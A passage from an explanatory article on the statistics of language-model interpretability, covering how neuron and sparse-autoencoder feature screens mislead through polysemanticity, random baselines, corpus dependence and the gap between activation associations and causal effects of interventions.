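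A readable description of a unit is not evidence of training either. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well on automatic measures of interpretability as features from the trained models. The scores were averages over many features, so particular features in the trained models may still reflect learning.

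### When one neuron responds to several concepts

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives two conditions for a neuron to correspond to the concept "blue". The neuron must be strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and changing its activation must move the model's output towards or away from blue things. A screen checks only part of the first condition, because it compares the neuron's activation on prompts containing the concept only with its activation on the other prompts the researcher chose.

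Many neurons fail the condition because they respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions, so each neuron takes part in several. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes such neurons as widespread in language models. Its method separates a neuron's activity into distinct concepts before describing it, and its descriptions predicted activations better than descriptions written in a single pass.

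A neuron of this kind can look simple if the researcher tests it on only one collection of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about events on particular dates, and in novels, they were about people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who looked at only one collection could have described the neuron confidently, but the description would have depended on which collection it was.

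The same thing happened with other neurons. Annotators looked at the ten top sentences for each of 25 neurons, and both found a pattern in 80% of cases, compared with 14% for random sets of ten sentences. Across four collections of text, the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space, where similar sentences lie near each other and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and share a topic.

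Random directions, which mix all the neurons, showed patterns in 82% of cases, so a readable pattern is weak evidence that the model uses that neuron as a unit of meaning. Randomly rotating the layer's activations, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists as a possible control, can test whether the neuron is special. A rotation changes the individual units but keeps everything a linear probe can read from the layer. If the rotated units score as high as the real neurons, the concept is in the layer but not in any particular neuron.

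Some of BERT's neurons did have a stable relationship to words. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of pairs of a neuron and a common word showed a steady rise or fall in the word's frequency as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four collections.

The false discovery rate is an average over repetitions of the study with new prompts from the same sources, so it can't reveal this dependence. If many of the harmful prompts are about chemistry, a chemistry neuron will pass the screen in every repetition. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several collections of prompts. To do this in a screen, the researcher can compute a p-value for each neuron in each collection and keep the neuron's largest. If a neuron lacks the association in even one collection, the probability that its largest p-value is at most t is still at most t, so the researcher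 can apply BH to these p-values without adjusting them. The list then contains neurons associated with the label in every collection tested, though the screen has less power to detect them.

Testing on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts also makes a neuron look more selective than it would where harmful prompts are rare. Suppose a neuron has an AUROC of 0.75 and its activations are normally distributed. About 24% of harmful prompts exceed a cutoff that 5% of benign prompts exceed. In a set with equal numbers of each, 83% of the prompts above the cutoff are harmful. If only one prompt in 100 is harmful, as might be true of ordinary use, about 5% of the prompts above the cutoff are harmful, and nearly all of the neuron's strong activity is a response to something else.

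### Searching for counterexamples

SAEs are supposed to separate concepts that single neurons mix together, but their features can also respond to a cue instead of the concept. Ma and colleagues explain why with a simplified mathematical model. Suppose text with reasoning adds a vector of length 1 to the activations along one fixed direction, for a recurring word such as "wait". Because people can express the same reasoning in many ways, it also adds a vector of length 1 spread randomly over 100 directions, with about 0.1 in each. An SAE keeps few features active by penalising activation. If the penalty subtracts 0.3 from every component and sets anything below 0.3 to zero, the cue's component falls from 1 to 0.7 and almost nothing remains of the others.

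Ma and colleagues first tested the "reasoning" features they had selected by inserting a few words into text without reasoning, which activated many of them. They then examined 248 features that had passed this test. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to generate a hypothesis about what each feature responded to and to write two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that activated the feature to at least half of its highest value on reasoning text. The other was a paraphrase of a reasoning text that kept the meaning but reduced the activation to less than a twentieth of that value. None of the 248 met the study's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "The problem asks".

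The standard is strict because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so a feature could fail even if it tracked reasoning well on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning could be spread over many features, or one feature could mix a cue with some aspect of reasoning. Their results count against calling any of these features "the reasoning feature", but don't show that the model lacks a representation of reasoning.

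Learning the features may also matter less than researchers hoped. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed either the directions of SAE features or their activation patterns at random values. These restricted SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on predicting labels from a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and did about as well at editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). In artificial data with known features, three of four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. A feature can therefore pass a screen, have a sensible description and be useful for editing without being one of the model's own units.

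### From activation to effect

A neuron can carry information that the rest of the network ignores. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, separate what a neuron encodes from what the model uses. They tested 300 descriptions GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, chosen from the best-scoring 0.6%. The neurons fired in 64% of the cases where their descriptions implied they would, and the descriptions covered only half of the cases where the neurons did fire. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

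Huang and colleagues tested whether the model uses a neuron by copying the neuron's activation from one prompt to another. The model completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If it relies on a neuron for the year, giving that neuron the activation it has on a prompt about 2010 should change the answer to 2011. They found no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their descriptions suggested. Each test changed a single neuron, so the tests could have missed a concept that many neurons represent jointly.

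Guo and colleagues tested whether features selected with BH for an association also have an effect. They used four language models with one SAE each and eleven tasks, such as naming a country's language or adding two numbers. On 7,063 prompts, they tested how important each feature was for predicting the probability that the model gave the right answer, and applied BH at q = 0.05 within each task. This selected between 24 and 481 feature-task pairs per model. They then intervened on the features using 1,755 other prompts.

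In one example, Gemma-2-9B is given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and assigns a probability of 0.349 to the completion "Turkish". BH selected 39 features for this task. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero raised the probability only to 0.353. Doing the same to the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the change to the activations was only a quarter as large. The importance ranking doesn't indicate that removing the lower-ranked feature would make the right answer more likely. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards by a rule that required the association ranking to do worse, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common the problem is.

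### Why associations do not determine effects

Ordinary prompts show how the output varies over the activations those prompts produce. An intervention can push the activations in a direction in which they never varied on those prompts. Two networks could have the same activations and outputs on every observed prompt but respond in opposite ways to that push, so no statistic computed from this data can tell them apart. Guo and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the network, the effect of such an intervention could have any size and either sign.

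For example, two features might always have the same activation, while the network uses only the second. A regression on the first feature would predict that increasing it by 1 raises the output by 1, but increasing it alone would have no effect. More prompts would not help, because the two activations would be the same on every prompt.

Steering typically adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations. In the experiments, nearly all of the typical steering intervention lay outside the directions in which activations varied across the observed prompts. This was partly because the experiments compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. Each group had at most eleven prompts, so the differences between their activations could span at most ten of the hundreds or thousands of dimensions in a layer.

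The researcher can use the network's internals to predict the effect of changing an activation. One backward pass, the computation used in training, gives the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. Multiplying the gradient by the planned change in activation gives the predicted effect on the output. Guo and colleagues compared this prediction with one from a linear probe, which used the slope of the output on the feature's activation at the last token. For ablations that changed the output, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%.

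The probe's figures are below 50% because the study counts a prediction of no change as wrong, and the probe predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive at the last token. A fairer comparison leaves those cases out and uses only the 331 feature-task pairs where both methods predicted a non-negligible change. The predicted signs agreed in 217 of these pairs (66%), which is better than guessing but far from reliable. Where the signs agreed, the probe typically overstated the effect by a factor of 7 to 11.

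Gradients describe the effects of small changes. They still almost always predicted the direction of the effect when the steering strength equaled a feature's highest observed activation. At five times that strength, the predicted effect was off by more than half its size for most of the BH-selected features.

### Candidates for an intervention

These results do not make association screens useless. Guo and colleagues conclude that they remain useful for finding candidates, which the researcher then tests by intervening. They also compared several ways of choosing up to ten features per task, setting each chosen set to zero on held-out prompts. The table gives the average size of the change in the log-probability of the right answer, in standard deviations:

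| Features chosen by | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.51 | 2.17 | 0.31 |
| Importance test with BH | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Difference in means | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Mann-Whitney test | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Probe slope | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

Selecting features by gradient worked best in three of the four models, but its advantage over the importance test with BH was not statistically clear when the analysis accounted for the choice of tasks. The comparison also favours the gradient method because it selects each set to have the largest total effect. Its features therefore push the answer in the same direction, while the other rules can select features whose effects partly cancel.

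An intervention that has no effect can also be misleading. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a small network in which two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting A to 0 doesn't change the output, because B still copies the input. But setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. Large networks often have such backup routes, so a researcher who only switches neurons off one at a time can dismiss neurons that the model uses.

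Ablation tests of the candidates also need a correction for multiple testing, but a much lighter one because there are far fewer candidates than neurons. Almost any ablation changes the output slightly, so a suitable p-value ranks the effect of ablating the candidate among the effects of ablating random units with similar activity. With 200 candidates instead of a million neurons, BH at q = 0.05 can report just one candidate if the researcher ablates at least 3,999 random units for comparison.
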